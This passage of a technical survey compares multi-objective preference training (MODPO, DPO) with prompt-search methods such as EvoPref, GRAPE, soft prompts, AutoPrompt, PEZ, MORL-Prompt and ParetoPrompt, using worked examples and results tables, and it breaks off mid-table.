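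But in MODPO, the rewards set only the size of each step, while the derivative of the policy's log-probabilities sets its direction. If a prompt $z$ replaces the parameters, the direction would have to be the derivative of $\log\pi(y\mid x,z)$ with respect to $z$, which does not exist. Training a second model to write the prompts restores a derivative, but only with respect to that model's parameters.

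### Training parameters without gradients

The other objection is that parameters can be trained without gradients. In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm that computes no gradients to train Mistral-7B-Instruct for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

Their method leaves the original model frozen and evolves a population of 32 low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, stored as two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product $BA$ is added to one of the model's large matrices. In each of 50 generations, the model answers the same 256 prompts with each adapter, and automatic graders score the answers on the three objectives. NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, favours adapters that few others dominate and breaks ties in favour of those in thinly populated parts of the front (crowding). The method creates new adapters by adding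 random noise to the parameters of the selected ones. With a probability of 0.3, it also blends an adapter with one from an archive, which keeps the best adapter found for each of up to 1,000 combinations of scores.

The results below are medians over 30 runs, and every method had 48 GPU hours. Coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups on which a method's accuracy exceeds 60%. ORPO is related to DPO but needs no reference model. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that Guo and colleagues ran on a weighted sum of the objectives.

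| Method | Uses gradients | Coverage | Accuracy on RewardBench | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 67.1% | 74.9% | 89.2% |
| ORPO | Yes | 70.0% | 75.0% | 89.7% |
| CMA-ES | No | 72.5% | 74.0% | 88.8% |
| EvoPref | No | 82.5% | 75.5% | 91.2% |

EvoPref's lead in coverage is large, but its other leads are small. Avoiding gradients explains little of the coverage gain, because CMA-ES also avoids them and finished only 2.5 points ahead of ORPO. When Guo and colleagues removed the crowding rule, EvoPref's coverage fell to 70.0%, the same as ORPO's. The safety figures are weaker evidence because the classifier Llama Guard both selected the adapters and evaluated the final replies. MODPO was not among the baselines, so the experiment does not compare gradient-based and gradient-free ways of handling several objectives.

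Still, EvoPref refutes the simple claim that training a model for several objectives takes backpropagation (the usual procedure for computing gradients). It does not help with strings, because its operations are arithmetic on parameters. Adding noise moves an adapter a small distance. Blending takes a weighted average of two adapters' matrices:

$$A'=\gamma A_1+(1-\gamma)A_2,\qquad B'=\gamma B_1+(1-\gamma)B_2,$$

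with $\gamma$ chosen at random between 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately keeps the new adapter as small as its parents, but the result is not the average of the two changes. At $\gamma=0.5$, the product $B'A'$ contains a quarter of each parent's change, and the other half consists of the cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which neither parent had. Guo and colleagues expect this to work for the same reason that averaging specialists works in rewarded soups. Removing the blending step cost 3.5 points of coverage.

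A derivative can also exist without anyone backpropagating through the model. Guo and colleagues cite MeZO, an earlier method that fine-tunes language models using forward passes alone. Methods of this kind estimate the slope of a loss along a random direction $v$ by evaluating it at two nearby settings of the parameters:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

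In principle, one could minimise MODPO's loss this way. So premise 1 holds if it means that the loss must change smoothly with something the developer can adjust. In practice, access to the parameters matters more than the ability to backpropagate, because a developer who can read and write the parameters can train the model with or without gradients, which is impossible for one who can only send it text.

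### Turning prompts into vectors

An obvious objection to premise 2 is that software routinely turns text into vectors. An *embedding model* maps each prompt to a list of numbers, giving similar prompts similar lists, and one can add, scale and shift these lists freely.

Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, search for prompts this way. They start with a pool of 5,014 prompts for mathematical problems, each already scored by Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. An embedding model represents each prompt as a vector of 128 to 768 numbers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then uses the scores seen so far to predict the score at every point in this space and how uncertain each prediction is. The predicted surface is smooth, so it has a gradient.

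The search alternates between two stages. It first uses five evaluations on the points that would most reduce its uncertainty about the local gradient. It then takes up to 30 steps, each in the direction with the largest expected gain, counting only the cases in which that direction improves the score. The point each step reaches almost never corresponds to a prompt, so the method moves to the nearest prompt in the pool and evaluates it.

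This worked well on the benchmark, measured by the logarithm of the gap between the best accuracy found and the best in the pool. Random search and two standard methods that model the whole space stalled between −2 and −4, while GRAPE and one other method fell below −10. One problem in 500 changes accuracy by 0.002, and a value below −10 means a gap much smaller than that, so both methods had in effect found the pool's best prompt.

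Yet the method only partly gets around premise 2. Its gradient comes from a surface estimated from a few hundred scores, and does not measure how the task model's probabilities respond to a change in the text. The search also cannot write new prompts, and Suwandi and Yin note that rounding to the nearest available prompt can limit progress even when the direction is right.

Small edits to a prompt can also have large effects. Shortening "answer fully unless the request would help someone cause harm" to "answer fully" reverses the instruction for harmful requests. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small, predictable effects, and no measure of distance between strings guarantees that.

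### Probabilities for replies that someone else wrote

For each comparison, MODPO's loss needs the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies under both the policy and the reference model, even if the policy would never generate either one.

Black-box access does not supply these log-probabilities, and sampling cannot estimate them in practice. If a reply has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole reply is about $8\times10^{-31}$, which is far too small to estimate by counting how often the reply appears. Some providers return log-probabilities for the model's own reply, but these do not help either.

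This obstacle disappears for a model that the searcher runs on their own hardware. The fixed model can then score both stored replies twice, once with the prompt $z$ in front of the input and once without it. Substituting these values into MODPO's loss gives a score for the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\Delta_i\right)\right].$$

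A search could compute this for every candidate and keep the one with the lowest value, without generating any replies. So with enough access, MODPO's loss carries over to prompts, and only the rule for reducing it does not. However, the prompt with the lowest loss may not be the best by MODPO's original objective, because the loss depends on the pairs in the dataset, while the objective depends on the replies the prompted model gives. The two agree at the optimum, but there may be no candidate that reaches it.

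### Three replies

To illustrate premise 4, suppose a model can give only three replies to a risky question: a safe partial answer, a full answer and a refusal. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards, already weighted and summed over the objectives, are 1.6, 0.4 and 1.0, and $\beta$ is 1.

The exact solution multiplies each reply's probability by the exponential of its reward, which gives 2.477, 0.448 and 0.544. These add up to $Z\approx3.468$, and dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.13 and 0.16. Now suppose the best available prompt makes the fixed model give the three replies with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The last column shows the quantity MODPO tries to maximise, which is the expected reward minus the KL divergence from the reference model.

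| Policy | Partial answer | Full answer | Refusal | Expected reward | Drift | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no prompt | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.1200 | 0 | 1.1200 |
| MODPO's optimum | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.3511 | 0.1076 | 1.2435 |
| With the prompt | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.5100 | 0.3701 | 1.1399 |

The prompt improves on the bare model but falls 0.1036 short of the optimum. That shortfall is exactly the KL divergence from the prompt's distribution to the optimum:

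$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.714}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.129}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.157}\approx0.1036.$$

In the derivation of DPO, the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. This identity holds however the policy was produced, so it also applies to a fixed model with a prompt prepended to its input. By MODPO's standard, the best prompt is the one that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. Prompt search can therefore pursue the same objective as MODPO, although it cannot use MODPO's update.

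MODPO's training converges when the log-ratio gap between any two replies equals the difference in their rewards (for $\beta=1$). The rewards of the partial answer and the refusal differ by 0.6, but the prompt produces a log-ratio gap of 1.97 between them. Gradient updates could reduce the excess by a hundredth at a time, but a prompt search, which has no such update, has to try another string and measure the three probabilities it produces.

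Even comparing prompts by this standard is difficult with black-box access. Averaging the rewards of sampled replies estimates the expected reward, but calculating the drift term requires probabilities. A search that ignores drift would select a prompt that always produces the partial answer, which has an expected reward of 1.6 but a value of only about 0.907, less than using no prompt. Whether this matters depends on how much one trusts the reward model.

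Choosing prompts at random can close some of the gap. If the operator adds the prompt to a random 56% of inputs, the overall probabilities are about 0.72, 0.16 and 0.12, and the value rises to 1.2342, which is 0.0093 below the optimum. But a mixture's probabilities are always averages of the individual prompts' probabilities, so if no prompt gave the partial answer more than 60% of the time, no mixture would either.

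### Which distributions a prompt can reach

How much premise 4 matters in practice depends on the range of behaviour that prompts can produce. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) describe this range using a term from control theory, the *reachable set*, which is every output that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce from a given starting point. They point out that text prompts make this set countable, meaning its members could be listed one by one. The possible distributions over even three replies form a continuum, so prompts must miss almost all of them.

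That sounds more damaging than it is, because a countable set can still come arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on a number line. Cheng and colleagues therefore ask whether prompts can reach a target to within a chosen tolerance. They divide the range of outputs into $N$ bins and sample prompts at random. Enough samples will hit every bin that receives at least a share $p$ of the outputs, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The number required is the larger of $N$ and

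$$\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, 104 samples are enough. The test needs only black-box access.

In one experiment, three small models wrote stories with a requested degree of formality between 0 and 1, and were told after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Larger models did better, but without examples, a 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

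These failures concern one set of prompt templates. Cheng and colleagues checked that some input did produce the requested levels of formality, so the reachable set was larger than the templates suggested, and a better search might have found those inputs. They also measured a property of single outputs, which is easier to control than a whole distribution.

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose target distributions for the next token and searched for five-token prefixes, using both real tokens and soft prompts, that would make a model produce them. Across four models from GPT-2 to Llama3-8B, the easiest targets to match put nearly all the probability on a few tokens or spread it almost evenly. Targets in between were hard to match even with soft prompts, and real tokens generally did worse. Models with random, untrained parameters showed the same pattern, so pre-training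 is not the cause.

Part of the difficulty is that a language model's last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from a much shorter vector, which limits the model to a small part of the space of next-token distributions. Ordinary fine-tuning does not remove that limit, so MODPO's assumption that every distribution is available is also an idealisation. Fine-tuning and prompting differ in degree on premise 4, because training can change how the model maps inputs to that vector, while a prompt can only choose among the vectors the fixed model already computes.

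Some of Wang and colleagues' results are encouraging for prompt search. The targets they found hard to match were mostly arbitrary distributions that nobody would want. Distributions produced by a language model were easier to match, even with real tokens and even when they came from a different model. MODPO's optimum is the model's own distribution with some replies made more likely and others less likely, so it is probably closer to these easier targets. Their search could also miss a good prefix, since its result varied with the starting point.

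Theory supports a limit on what prompts can do, though only for simplified models. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under mild assumptions about the weights, a single-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot learn certain datasets from a prompt of any length. By contrast, a simple network with trainable weights can memorise any dataset if it is wide enough. The proof covers soft prompts, so it also covers real tokens. Longer prompts do help within these limits. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), a theoretical bound on what a prompt can achieve in a self-attention layer grows linearly with the number of prompt tokens.

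### The best prompter and the best fine-tuned model

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, try to bound how much a developer loses by optimising prompts instead of fine-tuning. In their set-up, a small trainable model, the prompter, reads the user's input $x$ and writes a new version $x'$, which goes to the frozen model. If $\rho(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that the prompter writes $x'$, the system as a whole gives the reply $y$ with probability

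$$\tilde\pi_\rho(y\mid x)=\sum_{x'}\rho(x'\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x').$$

This is the mixing from the three-reply example, now over every rewrite the prompter might produce.

They train the prompter to maximise the expected reward of the final reply, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for drifting from the untrained prompter $\rho_0$. This is the usual preference-training objective with prompts in the place of replies, so it has the same kind of solution:

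$$\rho^{*}(x'\mid x)\propto\rho_0(x'\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,x')}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $R(x,x')$ is the average reward of the frozen model's replies to $x'$, judged as answers to the original input $x$. As in DPO, the solution assumes that every distribution is available, in this case over prompts.

The bound compares $J$, the expected reward, under the best fine-tuned model $\pi^{*}$ and under the best prompter. It assumes rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$:

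$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\tilde\pi_{\rho^{*}})\le r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi^{*},\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\rho_0}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x),\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho^{*}\,\|\,\rho_0)\big].$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of replies. The first term measures how far fine-tuning would move the frozen model. The second measures how much the untrained prompter's rewrites already change the replies. The last term, which is subtracted, is a lower bound on the gain from training the prompter.

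$J$ measures only reward, not the frozen model's drift, so this gap is different from the one in the three-reply example. In that example, the prompt has a higher expected reward than MODPO's optimum $\pi^{*}$ (1.51 against 1.35), so it beats the best fine-tuned model by Align-Pro's measure, but only because $\pi^{*}$ gives up some reward to stay close to the reference model.

The same example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the prompter either leaves the input alone or adds the prompt, each with probability 0.5 before training, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. After training it adds the prompt 69% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.39. The true gap is about −0.04, and the bound is 0.63. If $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the prompter always adds the prompt and the gap falls to −0.16, but the bound rises to 0.66, because a factor of $\lambda$ multiplies the last term. Trivedi and colleagues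 infer from the bound that limited drift in the prompter can be enough to match fine-tuning. That does not follow in general, because $\lambda$ and the available rewards determine how far the prompter drifts. If every rewrite leads to poor replies, no choice of $\lambda$ will help. An upper bound also cannot prove that prompting must fall short, which would take a lower bound that they leave to future work.

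Their experiments paired two small prompters, Phi-3.5-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with two frozen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three datasets of general instructions. In all twelve combinations, the trained prompter raised the average reward over the frozen model alone, with fine-tuning as the upper reference point. GPT-4 then compared 100 pairs of replies per combination. The prompter came out ahead in eleven combinations, typically by about 60 wins to 26, and tied in the other. Ten of the eleven leads are too large to be chance.

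There are two reasons to doubt the size of this gain. First, the prompter is instructed to rephrase the given text in detail for another language model, but the tests did not include an untrained prompter with the same instruction, so the results do not separate the benefit of training from that of rephrasing. Second, in one published example, the baseline's reply to a question about heart surgery begins by offering a "refined version of the text" for use by another language model. This suggests that the frozen model received the rephrasing instruction, when it should have received only the question. If this happened throughout, the baseline was weaker than it should have been.

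### Two meanings of "orthogonal"

Researchers often call two methods "orthogonal", but they sometimes mean that the methods share no technique and sometimes that the methods can be used together, so readers can infer more from the word than they should.

*BayesPO* (2026) is an example of the first usage. It describes a method that uses gradients to sample prompts, so it needs at least partial access to the model's internals. It calls this method orthogonal to Black-Box Prompt Optimization, an earlier method that learns from human preferences without such access, because the two "address different prompt optimization regimes". Here "orthogonal" refers to a difference in technique. The two methods cannot be combined on a model behind a provider's interface, because only the earlier one can be used there.

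MODPO and prompt search are orthogonal in the second sense. MODPO changes the model's parameters while prompt search changes its input, so a developer can train a model with MODPO and then search for a good prompt for it. In the first sense, only their updates are orthogonal, because both methods can use the same reward models and pursue the same objective.

Even when two methods can be combined, their gains may not add up. If MODPO reached its optimum in the three-reply example, any prompt that changed the trained model's distribution would lower the value. A prompt that shifted the distribution to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, for example, would lower it by 0.1036. Real training stops short of the optimum, so a prompt could still improve the trained model, but a prompt that helped the original model may have no effect on the trained one, or may harm it.

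### What still works for prompts

The parts of MODPO that deal only with finished text and its scores carry over to prompt search unchanged. A reward model scores a reply the same way whether it came from a fine-tuned model or a prompted one.

Weights carry over as a way to choose among prompts. Büssing and colleagues, for example, describe a utility function that combines a prompt's scores into a single number using a preference vector, which has the same role as MODPO's weight vector. Weights are easier to use here than in MODPO, because a search that has stored every prompt's separate scores can rank the prompts again under new weights, including zero, without calling the model again. But the ranking covers only the prompts the search has tried, and a weighted sum will still pass over a compromise like prompt C in the earlier example.

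Pairwise comparisons still work for prompts, but they only rank the candidates, whereas in MODPO they also determine how to change the policy. The Bradley-Terry formula can give each prompt a hidden score and predict how often annotators will prefer one prompt's replies to another's. Trivedi and colleagues cite a similar method called APOHF, which refines prompts from human preferences and uses an algorithm to choose which pair to compare next.

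Dominance also carries over, since it needs only the scores. *MORL-Prompt* (2024) kept a single model and optimised the prompts for several objectives at once, and contrasted this with training one policy per objective and merging them.

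## Cases where gradients do help to find prompts

Several prompt-search methods use gradients, even though it is impossible to differentiate with respect to a string. They instead take gradients with respect to either the vectors that the task model substitutes for words or the parameters of a second model that writes the prompts.

| Approach | Gradient with respect to | Access to the task model | Result |
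|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompts | Free vectors in place of words | White-box | Vectors that only this model can use |
| Gradient-guided choice of words | The vectors of the current words | White-box | A string |
| Trained prompt writers | The prompt writer's parameters | Usually black-box | A string, or a model that writes one for each input |

### Soft prompts

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an *embedding*, for every token in its vocabulary. Everything it computes afterwards changes smoothly with these vectors. A soft prompt skips the lookup and places a few free vectors, written together as $P$, in front of the input's embeddings. Training adjusts $P$ by gradient descent while the model's parameters stay fixed.

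MODPO's update works on a soft prompt without any change. The direction of each step becomes

$$\nabla_P\log\pi(y_w\mid x,P)-\nabla_P\log\pi(y_l\mid x,P),$$

which exists because $P$ consists of numbers. A soft prompt is in effect a small set of extra parameters. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, compare it to a constrained form of fine-tuning. A provider's text interface does not accept vectors, and another model cannot use them either, because its embeddings have a different size and meaning.

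The obvious way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each vector with the nearest token. According to Patel and colleagues, this loses all of the performance gain, and they suggest two reasons. Token embeddings are sparse in a very large space, so the nearest token is usually far away. The model has also been trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so it may behave erratically on vectors that fall between them.

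The rounded text can even be misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks and added a penalty that kept the vectors close to one of 62 irrelevant texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the penalty reduced accuracy only from 92.4% to 91.9%, yet the rounded prompts overlapped with the chosen texts by 98%. A soft prompt that classifies sentiment can therefore round to an instruction to reverse the sentiment. The effect was stronger for larger models and longer prompts.

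Ordinary training has no such penalty, and its results are less arbitrary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, a 2021 paper on soft prompts, reports that the tokens nearest to a trained vector tend to be related in meaning, although the full sequence is hardly readable. But Khashabi and colleagues' results show that these tokens are poor evidence of what a soft prompt does.

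### Choosing real words with a gradient

A search can avoid the rounding problem by keeping real tokens in the prompt throughout and using the gradient to decide which replacements to try. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, introduced an early version for language models. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and $g_j$ the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to it. Replacing this token with another token $v$ changes the log-probability by approximately

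$$\langle e_v-e_j,\;g_j\rangle.$$

A five-token prompt has 250,000 possible one-token replacements if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and a single backward pass can estimate the effect of all of them. AutoPrompt takes the most promising candidates for one position (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments), runs the model with each, and keeps the best.

The search has to run the model because the gradient estimate is reliable only for small changes in the embedding, and replacing a token rarely makes a small change. Suppose the log-probability depends on a two-number embedding $(a,b)$ through $a+0.5b-a^2$, and the current token is at $(0,0)$. The gradient there is $(1,0.5)$. A token at $(1,0)$ has an estimated gain of 1 but a real gain of 0. For a token at $(0,1)$, both gains are 0.5. The estimate therefore ranks the worse token first, and running the model with each token corrects the order.

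Shin and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. On film reviews, their prompts reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt and 96.7% for a fine-tuned model. The best prompt added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, combined real tokens with a soft prompt. Their algorithm, PEZ, keeps a soft prompt $P$ in the background. At each step it rounds $P$ to real tokens $P'$, computes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at $P'$, and applies that gradient to $P$:

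$$P'=\mathrm{round}(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P').$$

The background copy matters because it accumulates small steps. If two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line, and the gradient moves the prompt 0.2 towards 1 at each step, a method that keeps only the rounded prompt returns to 0 every time. In PEZ, the background copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, which rounds to 1.

On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, accuracy was 80.8% with no prompt, 88.1% with a PEZ prompt and 93.4% with a soft prompt. The PEZ prompt, which is made of real tokens, therefore gave a little under 60% of the soft prompt's gain. Unlike the soft prompt, it also worked on other models. It raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, which is more than eight times as large as GPT-2 Large, from 58.7% to 72.4%.

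PEZ does not always work. Patel and colleagues tried it with T5-small on yes-or-no questions, and its best accuracy was 38%, the same as with no prompt. Their soft prompts reached 62%. The two accuracies add up to 100%, as they would if the model always gave one answer without the soft prompt and always gave the other with it. The soft prompt may therefore not have learned the task either.

The more recent *BayesPO* uses the gradient to propose replacements and then accepts or rejects them at random. It aims to sample prompts $z$ from the distribution

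$$p(z)\;\propto\;P(z)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid z,x_i)\Big),$$

where $P(z)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt as a piece of text, and the sum measures how well the prompt predicts the desired outputs $y_i$ for a few example inputs $x_i$. This has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO, with $P(z)$ as the reference model, the sum as the reward and $\beta=1$. DPO trains a network to approximate such a distribution, whereas *BayesPO* draws samples from it without training anything.

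The sampler changes one token at a time. It favours replacements that the gradient predicts will help and whose embeddings are close to the current token's. If the forward and reverse changes are equally likely to be proposed, the sampler always accepts a replacement that makes the prompt more probable, and has a one-in-ten chance of accepting one that makes it a tenth as probable. Accepting some worse replacements lets the search escape from poor prompts that no single replacement improves. These decisions depend only on ratios of probabilities, so the normalising constant cancels, as it does in DPO. Changing every token at once worked badly, because the combined change often made the prompt much less probable and the sampler rejected it.

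The experiments started from instructions that Automatic Prompt Engineer generated for 24 small language tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, *BayesPO* raised average accuracy from 60.04% to 63.23%, with the largest gains where the original instruction described the task incorrectly. On some tasks, accuracy fell even though the prompts fitted the few training examples better. The sampler also takes a lot of computation to run.

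These methods can handle several objectives. Wen and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for the task and one for the prompt's fluency. A developer could also compute a separate gradient for each objective at the current tokens and combine the gradients with MGDA or PCGrad. But MGDA's guarantee covers only small steps, so it would not apply to replacing a token, and the search would still have to test each replacement on every objective.

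### Training a model to write the prompts

A trained prompt writer needs no gradient from the task model. The prompt writer is a policy $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ that gives each prompt $z$ a probability. If $R(x,z)$ is the reward that the task model's replies earn with that prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,R(x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big].$$

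Gradients can train a model that writes prompts even if the task model is a black box, because training needs only the reward's numerical value. Training differentiates the prompt writer's own probabilities, which change smoothly with its parameters.

Suppose a prompt-writing model chooses between two prompts with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. It picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ starts at 0. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $\theta$ is $0.2\times0.25=0.05$, and increasing $\theta$ by that amount raises the probability of the better prompt from 0.5 to about 0.512. Training gradually changes the probability of writing each prompt without changing the prompts themselves.

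A developer with white-box access to both models might instead try to backpropagate from the reply through the prompt to the writer, but the prompt's discrete tokens block this. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore trains the writer to imitate prompts known to produce correct answers. Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to choosing a token, generally gave worse results.

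Reinforcement learning of this kind now works with capable models. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stayed frozen. They tested the method on three reasoning tasks. For every task except Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles, Flash-Lite also received some of its earlier prompts, with their scores and written criticisms of the resulting errors. On Web of Lies, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 90.1%, compared with 67.5% for the evolutionary method GEPA. On a bracket-matching task, it rose from 63.3% to 91.3%, compared with 79.2% for GEPA. Both test sets had fewer than 50 examples, but the leads over GEPA were statistically significant. On the third task, resolving ambiguous pronouns, the lead over GEPA was too small to distinguish from chance.

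*Rewrite What Matters* (2026) uses the same approach to rewrite individual questions and rewards the writer when a frozen model answers the rewritten question correctly. Both systems optimise a single reward. With several objectives, the developer also has to decide how to use the scores to guide the writer.

### Four ways to combine rewards

*MORL-Prompt* compared four answers to that question. Its prompt writer combines a small frozen language model, DistilGPT-2, with a trainable network of 3.1 million parameters. In the main task, the prompt writer produces five-token prompts that make a frozen GPT-2 turn modern English into Shakespearean English. The rewards measure whether the output keeps the original content, sounds Shakespearean and has positive sentiment.

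One version of the writer maximises the average of the three rewards, and another maximises their product, averaged over the replies to a prompt. A third maximises the hypervolume of those replies, with each reply as one point and the reference point at zero. A fourth keeps the rewards separate and uses MGDA.

For a given average, the product is higher when the scores are balanced. A reply that scores 1 and 0 on two objectives has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on both, but its product is 0 instead of 0.25. In the earlier example with three prompts, C scores 0.45 on both objectives and has the highest product (0.2025, against 0.09 for A and B), though no weighted sum can select it.

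One unusually good reply can outweigh the rest when prompts are scored by hypervolume, a problem that the average product mostly avoids. Suppose one prompt produces nine replies that score 0.1 on both objectives and one that scores 0.9 on both, while a second prompt produces ten replies that score 0.6 on both. The first prompt has the higher hypervolume (0.81 against 0.36), even though nine of its ten replies are worse than any from the second. The second prompt has the higher average product (0.36 against 0.09).

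The results for style transfer are averages over three runs:

| What the writer optimises | Content | Style | Sentiment | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 | 30.9 |
| Product | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 | 36.0 |
| Hypervolume | 25.4 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 32.4 |
| MGDA | 22.4 | 66.5 | 38.1 | 31.2 |

The writer trained on average reward gained style but lost content, while the product version recovered content but lost some style, so neither dominates the other. The product score favours the product version, which trained on it, and *MORL-Prompt* also used that score to choose the checkpoint it reported for each method. The hypervolume version beat MGDA on all three rewards, though sometimes by less than a point, and that comparison does not depend on this choice.

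The methods differed less on the second task, translation from German with the small model Flan-T5. The product version scored 66.0 and the average-reward version 65.5, both ahead of hypervolume (63.2) and MGDA (62.9). Two of the three rewards measured similarity to the same reference translation, so there was less to balance.

MGDA could run here because the writer has parameters. At each step, the method samples eight prompts for an input, generates 128 outputs with each prompt, and scores every output on all three rewards. It then calculates a separate loss for the writer from each reward's scores. Each loss has a gradient with one entry for each of the writer's 3.1 million trainable parameters, so MGDA can find the shortest weighted average of the three gradients and update the writer with it. This requires no derivative of GPT-2 or of a prompt. MGDA could not combine the textual gradients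 in *When Gradients Collide* (2026) this way, because they are written criticisms and have no norm or inner product.

Noisy gradient estimates may be one reason for MGDA's weak results. A small MGDA step is guaranteed to help every objective when the gradients are exact, but *MORL-Prompt* had to estimate them from a few sampled prompts.

### ParetoPrompt: a preference loss for pairs of prompts

*Pareto Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces ParetoPrompt, a method that trains the prompt writer on pairs of prompts. The training uses only whether one prompt dominates the other, so the rewards are never combined. ParetoPrompt is the closest counterpart to DPO in multi-objective prompt search.

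In each round, a reference copy of the writer produces two prompts for the same input. The task model replies with each prompt, and automatic graders score the results on every objective. The loss depends on the log-ratio gap, which has the same form as in MODPO but with prompts in place of replies:

$$h_\theta(z_1,z_2)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_2\mid x)}.$$

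If $z_1$ dominates $z_2$, the method applies one of two preference losses to $h=h_\theta(z_1,z_2)$:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad \ell_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

The DPO loss always falls as $h$ increases, so training keeps pushing the two prompts' probabilities apart. The *identity preference optimisation* (IPO) loss is instead lowest at a target value of $h$. The experiments use $\tau=0.5$, which sets the target at $h=1$, where the odds of writing the better prompt rather than the worse one are $e\approx2.7$ times the reference copy's. Above the target, the loss pushes $h$ back down, which reduces overfitting.

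If neither prompt dominates, the method uses a third loss:

$$\ell_{\text{nd}}=\lambda\max(|h|-\epsilon,\,0).$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, this loss is zero while the odds between the two prompts stay within about 10% of the reference copy's, and grows in proportion to any difference beyond that. The loss prevents the writer from dropping one good trade-off for another. Prompts A, B and C from the earlier example are all non-dominated, so there is no reason to suppress C. In an experiment without this loss, the writer's prompts clustered in one part of the front.

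The third loss preserves the reference copy's preferences, so it does not make non-dominated prompts equally likely. If the reference copy almost never writes C, the loss will not make C common. Training replaces the reference copy with the current writer at regular intervals, so small shifts within the tolerance could add up.

### Results, cost and the number of objectives

The main test was to turn negative restaurant reviews into positive ones. Its objectives were positive sentiment, similarity to the original content, and fluency of the prompt. DistilGPT-2 with a small trainable network again generated the prompts, each five tokens long, and GPT-2 XL was the task model. Each method produced 64 prompts per review for the final test. The hypervolumes below are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

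| Method | What guides the search | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | Sum of the scores | 572 (135) |
| Product | Product of the scores | 725 (45) |
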